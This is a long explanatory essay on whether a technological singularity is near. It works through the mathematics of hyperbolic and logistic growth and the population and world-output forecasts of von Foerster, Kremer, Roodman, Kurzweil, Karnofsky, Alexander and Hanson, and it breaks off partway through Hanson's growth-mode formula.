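# Is the technological singularity near, and what would it mean if progress levelled off near the limits of the possible?

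## Growth curves, singularities and ceilings

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that ordinary forecasting breaks down, usually because machines have taken over the work of invention. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. The case for it rests partly on an argument about machines that design better machines and partly on the shape of the historical record. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put world output in 10,000 BCE at about $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people living on $400 each. By 2019 output had reached about $74 trillion, twice its level in 2000. On an ordinary chart, the line stays close to zero for millennia and then rises almost vertically.

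Some people read the upturn as a sign that growth will soon accelerate again. Others point out that the growth rate in the richest countries has held steady for more than a century, or that nothing physical grows forever. Judging between these views takes a little mathematics, because growth that gets "faster and faster" can follow several curves, which lead to very different outcomes.

### Four kinds of growth

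Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each unit of time (dx/dt = c), while exponential growth adds a fixed percentage (dx/dt = gx). The doubling time for exponential growth is about 0.69/g, so a quantity growing at 2% a year doubles roughly every 35 years, however large it gets.

Hyperbolic growth needs one small change to the exponential equation:

dx/dt = ax^(1+b), with b above zero.

If dx/dt = ax^(1+b), with a and b positive, the growth rate of x is ax^b, which rises as x rises. For example, if a is 0.02, b is 1 and x starts at 1, then dx/dt = 0.02x² and the growth rate begins at 2% a year. After 25 years, both x and its growth rate have doubled, so the next doubling takes only 12.5 years, and the one after that 6.25. The sum 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … converges to 50, so x doubles infinitely many times before year 50 and becomes infinite at that point. The exact solution is x = 50/(50 − t).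 Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the general formula for the time at which x becomes infinite as x₀^(−b)/(ab), where x₀ is the starting value.

Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, has a ceiling K:

dx/dt = gx(1 − x/K).

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is very nearly exponential. The yearly increase is largest when x reaches half of K, the inflection point, and then falls towards zero. The table shows all four curves from the same start, with c, g and a at 0.02 and the logistic ceiling at 10.

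| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 37.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 49 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.7 | infinite | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.4 | – | 4.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 55 | – | 8.6 |

For the first 25 years all four stay close together, and anyone measuring with a 20% error would struggle to say which was which.

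Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot pointed out in 1960 that hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, requires contact between the members of a population. Roodman takes their article on world population as his starting point. If two separate populations each grow at 2%, their combined population also grows at 2%, even if the two never meet. In hyperbolic growth, the rate depends on total size, so members must affect one another. For instance, people copy one another's inventions, and a larger population has more inventions to copy.

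Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. An equation with a finite-time singularity must stop describing the world by the date of the singularity, but it doesn't show how early it will fail or what will replace it.

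Not all superexponential growth (growth whose percentage rate itself rises) is hyperbolic. The demographer Ronald Lee built a model in 1988 whose solutions are exponentials of exponentials, which speed up forever but stay finite at every date. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) discusses a simple equation in which knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X raised to a power φ. Growth is exponential only when φ is exactly 1. With φ above 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date, and with φ below 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. Some economists have argued that only the exponential case is plausible, since infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that no abstract model has to hold for all time, and that a curve that eventually fails may still fit the present and the near future. That seems right, but a hyperbola that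 fits the past may also have stopped holding already.

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, because the factor (1 − x/K) shrinks as x rises towards the ceiling K. A single logistic curve therefore cannot produce a record in which growth rates rise for thousands of years. Anyone who accepts that record and also expects a ceiling needs either a succession of S-curves, each steeper than the last, or a mixed curve such as dx/dt = ax²(1 − x/K), which behaves like a hyperbola at first and like a logistic later.

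### What the axes do to a curve

These curves are hard to tell apart on a chart with an ordinary linear axis. A quantity that doubles every 35 years doubles twenty times in 700 years and ends about a million times larger than it began. On a linear chart, it stays below 1% of its final height until roughly year 468, which on a printed page is about the thickness of the axis, and then it shoots up, even though its growth rate never changes. If the same chart ends at year 350, the line first rises visibly around year 118, in a stretch that looks flat on the longer chart. Any exponential looks like a "hockey stick" after enough doublings, and the position of the bend depends on where the chart stops.

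A logarithmic axis fixes this by spacing equal ratios equally, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Faster-than-exponential growth bends upward. A logistic curve starts straight and then flattens.

World output over the long run bends upward even on a log scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. Using Roodman's data, Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that annual growth first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The early numbers are rough, but if they are even approximately right, world output did not follow a single exponential through history, and its hockey-stick shape on an ordinary chart is more than an effect of the axis.

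The shape of the growth curve still depends on the period charted. Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* includes two accurate charts of the same output series, both on a logarithmic axis. The chart starting in 1950 looks like a straight line, while the one starting in 5000 BC steepens until it is close to vertical.

Roodman's essay uses a third kind of chart, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one shows the years remaining before a chosen end date, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the end are equally spaced. On this chart, world output closely follows a straight line. But someone must choose the end date before drawing the axis (Roodman used 2047, the median date from his statistical model), so the chart displays a fitted hyperbola and cannot by itself confirm that growth is hyperbolic.

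### Three meanings of "singularity"

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Most of the argument relies on three of them, and "the singularity is near" means something different under each.

The most literal meaning of "singularity" is a quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a version for computers that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. Each doubling then also doubles the designers' speed, so the first takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The arithmetic is the same as in the hyperbolic example. Chalmers, a philosopher, notes that physics rules out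 infinite speed, and hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. But he thinks the argument gives some reason to expect speed and intelligence to rise until they approach physical limits.

A divergence is near if few years remain before the blow-up date. On a true hyperbola, the number of years remaining is 1 divided by the product of b and the current growth rate. With b equal to 1, growth of 2% a year leaves 50 years, 10% leaves ten, and 100% leaves one. If the growth rate stops rising, the predicted date moves later, and the curve either was never a hyperbola or has stopped being one.

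The second meaning of "singularity" is a horizon beyond which people cannot predict events. Its best-known statement is by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his account, it would result from the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones, whether through AI, computer networks, links between people and machines, or biology. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth, and reported that writers of technically careful science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future". People would be unable to predict events if the agents shaping them made choices people could not foresee, even if no quantity became infinite.

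Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so for him "near" meant within about a working lifetime. But a horizon beyond which we can't predict is less definite than the date at which a growth curve goes to infinity, because it depends on what we are trying to predict. For example, astronomers could still predict eclipses long after economists had become unable to predict wages. Vinge also described a world without a singularity. Hardware performance would level off because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, and people would probably see the result as a golden age that was also "an end of progress".

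The third meaning is the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers treats this as the core sense of "singularity" and sets out the reasoning in three steps: there will be human-level AI; soon after, AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

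Most of the dispute is about the third step, because a chain of improvements need not run away. If every gain makes possible a further gain half its size, the total never reaches twice the first one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. For it to run away, each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. More recent work is about which feedback loop would have to meet that condition. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions that need only better software from ones that also need better chip technology, and from ones that need greater chip production as well.

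In this sense, "near" covers two intervals that can differ greatly in length: the wait for the first machine that is better than people at designing machines, and the time from then until something far beyond it. Good thought it more likely than not that the first machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it was not. Chalmers, to be conservative, allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each step after it.

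People often run these meanings together, and in their strong forms they conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Nobody can make that forecast if Vinge is right, and the trend will break upward long before then if Good is. Sandberg also lists a sense in which the singularity is the inflection point of an S-curve, where change is fastest before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that this is only a definition, with no argument attached. It is still worth keeping as a description of where we might be now, because someone living through the steepest part of an S-curve would see much of what someone approaching a divergence sees.

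### From curves to economies

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Economists commonly split its growth into population growth, catch-up growth in poorer countries adopting existing technology, and frontier growth, the rise in output per person in the richest economies. The United States is usually used to represent the frontier. Its output per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820 in Roodman's figures, and Davidson puts frontier growth since 1900 at about 2%.

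Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The world economy would then double in under three years, compared with 23 years at 3% growth. The definition depends on the rate of growth rather than the type of curve, so steady exponential growth above 30% is explosive, while hyperbolic growth is far too slow to qualify in its early centuries.

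Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2016. He defined it by its effects so that it wouldn't require a machine with every human ability. A system that could do all the work of human scientists in developing some epoch-making technology would probably count, as would systems that could do, at similar cost, the jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that readers underestimated the bar because they kept confusing it with the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history to show that the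 original industrial revolution had a greater effect than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. Other researchers define transformative AI by growth itself, as AI that makes gross world product grow by 20 to 30% a year.

People draw three different forecasts from this evidence. Those who expect an explosion treat the ten-thousand-year record as the better guide. They argue that growth has led to faster growth, that the steadiness of the past century is a pause in this acceleration, and that AI could end the pause. Those who expect steady growth answer that the modern economy works differently from the premodern one, that all the reliable data come from the modern one, and that about 2% a year at the frontier remains the sensible forecast. Those who expect saturation think the steep stretch is the middle of an S-curve that flattens near technological maturity, a state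 in which a civilization has attained nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. These views are partly compatible. Karnofsky reads the infinity in Roodman's extrapolation as the fastest growth possible before the world hits its limits, which would be an explosion followed by saturation. He also argues that even 2% a year cannot last another ten thousand years. Most of the practical disagreement is about whether another acceleration comes before the flattening, and whether either comes this century.

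## The case that history points to an explosion

Over the long run, population and output grew faster as they got larger. Those who expect another acceleration consider this link between size and growth the central fact of economic history. They think they know its cause and see no good reason why the link should have ended permanently in the twentieth century. The first dated forecast based on it used population, and the forecast date passed in November 2026.

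### The population forecast for November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday* that the growth rate of a species with language can rise with its numbers. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they crowd one another, and then level off along a logistic curve. But people who communicate form coalitions, and a large enough coalition is in effect a single player in a game against nature. Each new member can make the others better at surviving.

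The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, checked the idea against 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Their best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, and the end date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to about 13 November, which was a Friday and also von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out.

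The joke rested on a date that seemed remarkably stable. The engineers calculated that Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve, since technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations.

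For thirty years the forecast was, if anything, too low. The table compares the formula's mid-year values with population figures, which come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) up to 1990 and from Yakovenko for 2023.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

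In 1990 there were still more people than the formula predicted, although the population growth rate had peaked in 1968. The formula implied growth of 2.7% a year by 1990, but the actual rate over the 1980s was 1.8%. A series can stay close to a hyperbola for decades after its growth rate has fallen below the rate the curve implies, so growth rates are the first thing to check when testing whether hyperbolic growth is continuing.

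Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, showed the break by plotting 1 divided by population for the years from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If population follows a hyperbola like this one, that inverse falls to zero in a straight line. Between about 1800 and 2000 the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030, within a few years of the date forecast in 1960. After 2000 they bend away from it.

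Yakovenko's refit also weakens the idea that one law holds throughout history. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve, which would not have reached infinity until the year 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year, for a given population, roughly quadrupled. He attributes this to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the 1960 curve's end date mainly reflects growth over three unusual centuries, and much less any process as old as language.

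Yakovenko then predicts a peak. He replaces the years remaining, 2030 − t, with √((2030 − t)² + 32²), which never reaches zero, so the singularity becomes a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. On his curve the population then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, a web page he updated in February 2026, still gives 2030 as the date of the peak. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, according to its 2024 projections.

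The UN date looks much safer than Yakovenko's. The world had 8.06 billion people in mid-2023, and at close to 1% growth a year it would pass his ceiling of 8.23 billion within about two years, so it has probably passed it already. The steep decline he forecasts after 2030 comes from the symmetry of his formula, since no data exist for that side of the curve. On either forecast, though, hyperbolic population growth is over.

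### Why growth might rise with size

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster because people cooperate. Kremer, an economist, derived the same relation from the older ideas that technology limits population and that a larger population contains more inventors.

His simplest model starts with output, which depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

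Y = A·p^α, with α between 0 and 1.

Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as people crowd onto the land. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles where income equals ȳ, at

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, and a 1% improvement in technology lets the land support about 3% more people at the same standard of living.

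The second idea depends on a peculiarity of inventions. One farmer's use of a plough keeps others from using it, but one farmer's use of the *idea* of a plough doesn't, and inventing it costs the same whether a thousand people copy it or a billion. Kremer gives every person the same small chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is g·p, where g measures research productivity per person. Since population moves with technology, its growth rate is

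g·p/(1−α).

The population growth rate is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with b equal to 1. Population here means everyone who can eventually share ideas. Belgium can be richer than the more populous Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) without contradicting this equation, because Belgians use inventions from all over the world.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at the start of the period, and found that annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. The fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as it should if the model is right. The relation also held when he used only data from after 200 BCE, and in three other sets of estimates. If we start from the 5.33 billion people of 1990 and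 apply Kremer's slope, population becomes infinite about 36 years later, in 2026. The striking match with the date predicted in 1960 is only weak evidence, because both calculations use overlapping guesses about the same past.

A correlation over time could also come from something else rising over the same period. Kremer therefore compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island near Tasmania. He assumed that they all started with similar technology and with populations in proportion to their land. The larger regions would then have had more inventors and should have pulled ahead.

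| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

By 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, with their farms, cities and calendars, and then by the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia. Tasmanians came fourth. They lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is counted.

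The test is ingenious but small. A bigger landmass also has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating, which would help farming develop regardless of the number of inventors. The model also matches the ranking of population densities better than the densities themselves. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's density, it gave 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if technology advances at the same pace everywhere, regardless of population.

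Kremer expected population growth to slow as people got richer, not to carry population to infinity. In the fuller version of his model, technology keeps speeding up, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Income therefore grows faster than population, and richer parents have fewer children, which ends the hyperbolic growth. Kremer published this 25 years after the population growth rate peaked, so he was explaining a slowdown that had already begun, but his assumptions also account for the earlier acceleration.

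After that, the growth of technology depends on φ, the exponent that measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, technology grows at a rate set by the size of the population. If φ is below 1, its growth rate eventually settles at a multiple of population *growth*, and so fades if the population stops growing. Kremer combined the ancient and modern evidence and estimated φ at about 0.4. If that is right, human inventors alone can't keep the acceleration going once birth rates have fallen.

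### World output and the year 2047

Output growth did not slow as much as population growth. Roodman considers output the better measure of a society's capacity to innovate, and he reran the argument with gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His main estimate leaves out earlier dates because the numbers are so conjectural, and because ideas must have spread very differently before people had language.

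The ancient figures are reconstructions. Roodman took population from the same historical atlas that Kremer used, and income per person from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so one can estimate output largely from population. He gave the oldest observations about a third as much weight as modern ones.

On Roodman's straight-line chart of output, even the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples. The line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times the output of 2007, and goes to infinity in 2047. But a smooth line leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects last. A plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its later growth rate, if growth depends on size. To allow for this, Roodman borrowed mathematics that financial economists use to price stock options. Put informally, his equation is

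growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks,

where Y is GWP, s reflects how much of its output society reinvests, and δ is a slow decay. The important number is B, the scale effect. With B at zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman estimates it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that a doubling of output raises the reinvestment part of the growth rate by 46%.

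Roodman then used the fitted equation to simulate alternative histories. In one batch of twenty, each starting from the output of 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. Real output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such runs. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but from the 2019 level, the chance of no explosion was about 1 in 10^69. The median explosion came in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

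Those odds don't deserve much weight because, as Roodman acknowledges, they assume the model's equation is correct. They account only for bad luck and imprecise estimates of the parameters.

Errors about the distant past change the date fairly little. When Roodman shrank or inflated the historical figures by their estimated margins of error, adjusting the ancient ones most, the date moved only to 2050 or 2043. Starting from one million BCE gave 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he entered the data after 1950 by decade or by year. Recent growth affects the date more. When he stopped the series at 2000 in one check, the median explosion came in 2031, sixteen years earlier than when he included the next nineteen years of data.

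The date slips because output has been growing more slowly than the curve requires. The number of years left before a hyperbola goes to infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. With B at 0.55, a curve that goes to infinity in 2047 must be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Actual growth since 2000 had averaged 3.7%, which gives 49 years, or about 2068, later than the end of Roodman's range. Output in 2019 was close to the level the curve required but was growing little more than half as fast. Population was in a similar position in 1990.

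Roodman found the same weakness with another test. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated the path forward and checked where real output fell among the results. If the model were right, the points would be scattered evenly, with no runs of high or low values. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all low, and in the technical paper he dates the shortfall from 1960. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than history would suggest.

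So the model's predictions are sometimes too high and sometimes too low over the past two centuries, the period with the best data. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can yet tell a permanent change from a pause of a century or so. Statisticians' further objections to fits of this kind belong with the case for steady growth.

### Infinity as a sign of instability

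Roodman's other argument is theoretical. Robert Solow's standard growth model settles at a constant rate of growth because Solow assumed that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, unaffected by the economy. This was a sensible simplification, but taken literally it means that a rich society invents no faster than a poor one. Roodman let output feed back into technology as it does into factories.

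In his example, one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles every input. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. There is now four times as much output to reinvest, so each input gains four units instead of one, rising from 2 to 6. Inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. The next round multiplies output by 49.

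Economic growth can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the resources going into research grow fast enough to compensate. In Roodman's example economy, output could settle at a constant level only if each doubling of technology made research spending at least 500 times less productive. US data for 1930 to 2015 suggest a factor of about eight.

He also argues that the burden of proof falls on those who expect steady growth, because economists have a simple explanation for acceleration but none as simple for two centuries of steady growth in the most advanced economies. The best candidate is steady population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at much the same pace.

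This is a good argument against treating 2% annual growth as a law of nature, but a weaker argument that growth will explode. In Roodman's model, every input grows with output, including the number of workers, but parents in rich countries no longer have more children as output grows.

Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output either. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities in a model "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A singularity suggests that something that could safely be left out of the model at low growth rates has begun to matter. One candidate is the time inventions take to spread. In the equations, they spread instantly, but with a delay, output would become enormous without becoming infinite. People would also change how much they save, invest and consume as the world changed, and the model holds those habits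 nearly fixed.

Roodman also tried adding the natural world, which the model had left out. In this version natural resources start out plentiful and sunlight renews them by 0.1% a year, but production uses them up. At first they speed growth, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. Then the economy consumes them far faster than sunlight can replace them, and output falls to zero as they run out. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, since people might switch to clean energy or otherwise respond in time. But the result shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without output going to infinity.

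The economy doesn't settle down in either ending. When growth depends on size, a small advantage or setback compounds. Roodman ran one simulation twice, with starting stocks of capital, skills and technology of 0.03117 and then 0.03107. The first economy exploded around 1800, and the second sank into permanent poverty. He therefore takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a warning that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of smooth growth suggest, and that it could shoot up, collapse or do some of each. This claim is more modest than "explosion in 2047", and the model's poor fit to recent decades weakens it less.

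### Accelerating technology and three possible endings

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known advocate of the singularity, arrives at a similar date by looking at technology directly. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he argues that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers by hand and then used computers to design better ones. Better tools shorten the next stage, and success attracts more money and talent, so progress speeds up.

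Any particular technology eventually runs out of room for improvement, but Kurzweil argues that people then look harder for a replacement. Computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the amount of calculation a dollar could buy grew exponentially throughout. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he again predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, the same dates he had given in 2005. He expects that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence about a millionfold.

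Kurzweil's 2045 and Roodman's 2047 mark different things. Roodman's date is when a curve fitted to world output becomes infinite. An exponential curve for computing has no such point, so Kurzweil has to choose a level of machine intelligence that he thinks would transform life and work out when the trend will reach it. Computing power could grow exactly as he expects without bringing about that transformation, if it is the wrong thing to measure.

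Kurzweil also points to the shrinking gaps between milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. But someone has to choose the milestones, and recent ones come to mind more easily. Karnofsky makes a similar case from Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery. Of its 654 pages, 553 cover the years after 1500, though it begins in 4 million BC. He concedes that reference works may favour the recent past, but thinks the impression is accurate anyway. That seems right when comparing the last five centuries with everything before them. However, we would need to know whether discovery has sped up or slowed down since 1950, and a page count doesn't measure that.

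Karnofsky's main argument, which doesn't need a fitted curve, is that growth can't continue at its present rate indefinitely. Growth of a few percent a year is only a couple of centuries old, though it feels normal because it has lasted longer than anyone can remember. He calculates from the number of atoms in the galaxy that even 2% a year could not continue for another 8,200 years. Our century would then be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, even if nothing dramatic happened in it. He sees three ways for the present rate to end. In stagnation, growth fades as the world runs out of discoveries and resources. In an explosion, growth speeds up and hits those same limits much sooner. In a collapse, a catastrophe destroys civilization or leaves one that never again grows as fast as ours.

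This is hard to dispute over thousands of years. But growth that faded over fifty centuries would count as stagnation, and the people living through it might never notice. The argument gives no reason to expect the change in our lifetimes. Karnofsky's reasons for expecting it that soon are the long record of acceleration and the prospect of a technology, such as sufficiently advanced AI, that could copy human minds or do the same work. He notes that researchers still disagree about the shape of the growth curve. Kremer's feedback loop weakened when higher incomes stopped leading to more children. If machines can do the inventing, a richer world could build more inventors regardless of the birth rate.

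## The case that growth has settled or moves in steps

Kremer's feedback loop works only if rising wealth leads to more people, and it no longer does. Some conclude that growth has settled at a steady rate. Others think history consists of a few long stretches of steady growth with jumps between them. Both groups reject the single smooth curve that Kremer and Roodman fitted, but only the first has a reason to expect growth over the next century to resemble growth over the last.

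### Steady growth at the frontier

US output per person has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, and Davidson finds similar trends in other rich countries. The hyperbolic models instead require growth to speed up as an economy gets larger. Frontier economies grew 10- to 15-fold over the 120 years to 2020, and on Roodman's estimate of the scale effect, even a tenfold increase should have made them grow about three and a half times as fast.

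The comparison isn't exact, because Roodman's model describes the world as a whole. But Davidson points out that world output can't accelerate for long unless the frontier does too. When Roodman fitted his model to French output per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the model's median prediction.

This levelling did not show in world output for decades, because poorer countries were catching up and population growth was still rising. In *The Reality of Economic Growth*, DeLong puts world population growth at 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1800, 0.6% in the nineteenth century, 0.9% from 1900 to 1950 and 1.9% from 1950 to 1975. It then slowed to 1.6% for the rest of the century.

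Growth has stopped accelerating before and later sped up again, so Davidson compared the present pause with earlier ones. World output grew only 1.7-fold from 200 BCE to 1000 CE and not at all between 1200 and 1400, but it has grown 5.4-fold since 1970 without accelerating. The recent pause therefore covers more doublings in fewer years, and doublings should matter more than years if the size of the economy drives its growth. He takes this as weak evidence that something systematic has changed.

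Economists mostly expect the steady rate to continue. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, they forecast on average that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that the rate would stay below 5%. However, the survey showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and they rated their own expertise on the question at 6 out of 10. Their forecasts are better evidence of how economists extrapolate from the twentieth century than of whether they have considered and rejected a longer view.

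### The demographic transition

The usual explanation for the levelling is the demographic transition, in which a country moves from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, so the population grows quickly for some decades. Then parents choose to have fewer children, even though they could afford more.

Davidson says birth rates in rich countries began to fall around 1880. After that, extra output made people richer and better educated but did not increase their number. Machines and buildings still accumulated as output grew, but that feedback alone was too weak to keep raising the growth rate.

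Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave this argument its best-known form in his Slate Star Codex essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019). He credits most of the ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His main chart shows how long the world economy took to double at different dates. Doubling times shrink along a roughly straight line for thousands of years, then stop shrinking around 1960. Alexander argues that this happened because the industrial economy turned wealth into machines instead of people, and machines can't invent things.

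The industrial revolution hardly appears on that chart. In Alexander's account, total output stayed on its old path and began to grow faster than population, as in Kremer's fuller model. Alexander calls the idea speculative and admits that it fits British data less well than world data.

The date in his title is too early for population. Population growth did not fall behind von Foerster's formula until the 1970s, some ninety years after birth rates began to fall in the richest countries. We should expect that lag if the transition reached one country after another, but it means that no single year marks the break.

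Alexander's readers argued about another date, the end date he chose for his chart. Like Roodman's straight-line chart, it shows time as the number of years left before that date. Alexander used 2020, a choice he described as arbitrary. One reader redrew the chart with 2050 and then 2100, and found that a straight line now passed close to the recent points as well.

A later end date makes the same slowdown look much less like a break, because doubling times on a hyperbola shrink in proportion to the years left. Between 1960 and 2000, the years left before 2020 fall from 60 to 20, so a hyperbola ending in 2020 requires doubling times to shrink by two-thirds. The years left before 2100 fall only from 140 to 100, so a hyperbola ending in 2100 requires doubling times to shrink by less than a third. The reader also complained that the chart left out awkward points, such as those near 1 CE and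 the periods when output fell.

Alexander answered that the pattern looks much the same with the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, which needs no reference year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots growth this way and finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy over five orders of magnitude. I think Alexander is right on the main point, because doubling times measured in years stopped shrinking after the middle of the twentieth century. The reference year affects only how surprising that looks.

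### Hanson's growth modes

If growth has been steady for a century, it may also have been steady for long periods before that, at much lower rates. Hanson (1998) fitted the whole record as a sequence of such periods in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. His May 2000 revision uses a series of 54 points that begins two million years ago. Most of the series comes from DeLong, who estimated early output from population. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted newer population estimates based partly on genetic evidence.

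Hanson's first version adds several exponentials. The fastest-growing term starts so small that it makes no visible difference for a long time, but it eventually outgrows the rest. Hanson chose the starting sizes and growth rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. He needed four terms for a good fit, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious kind of economy. It seemed to be needed only because the industrial revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows.

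He therefore tried a second version, with three modes and an adjustable transition between each pair:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

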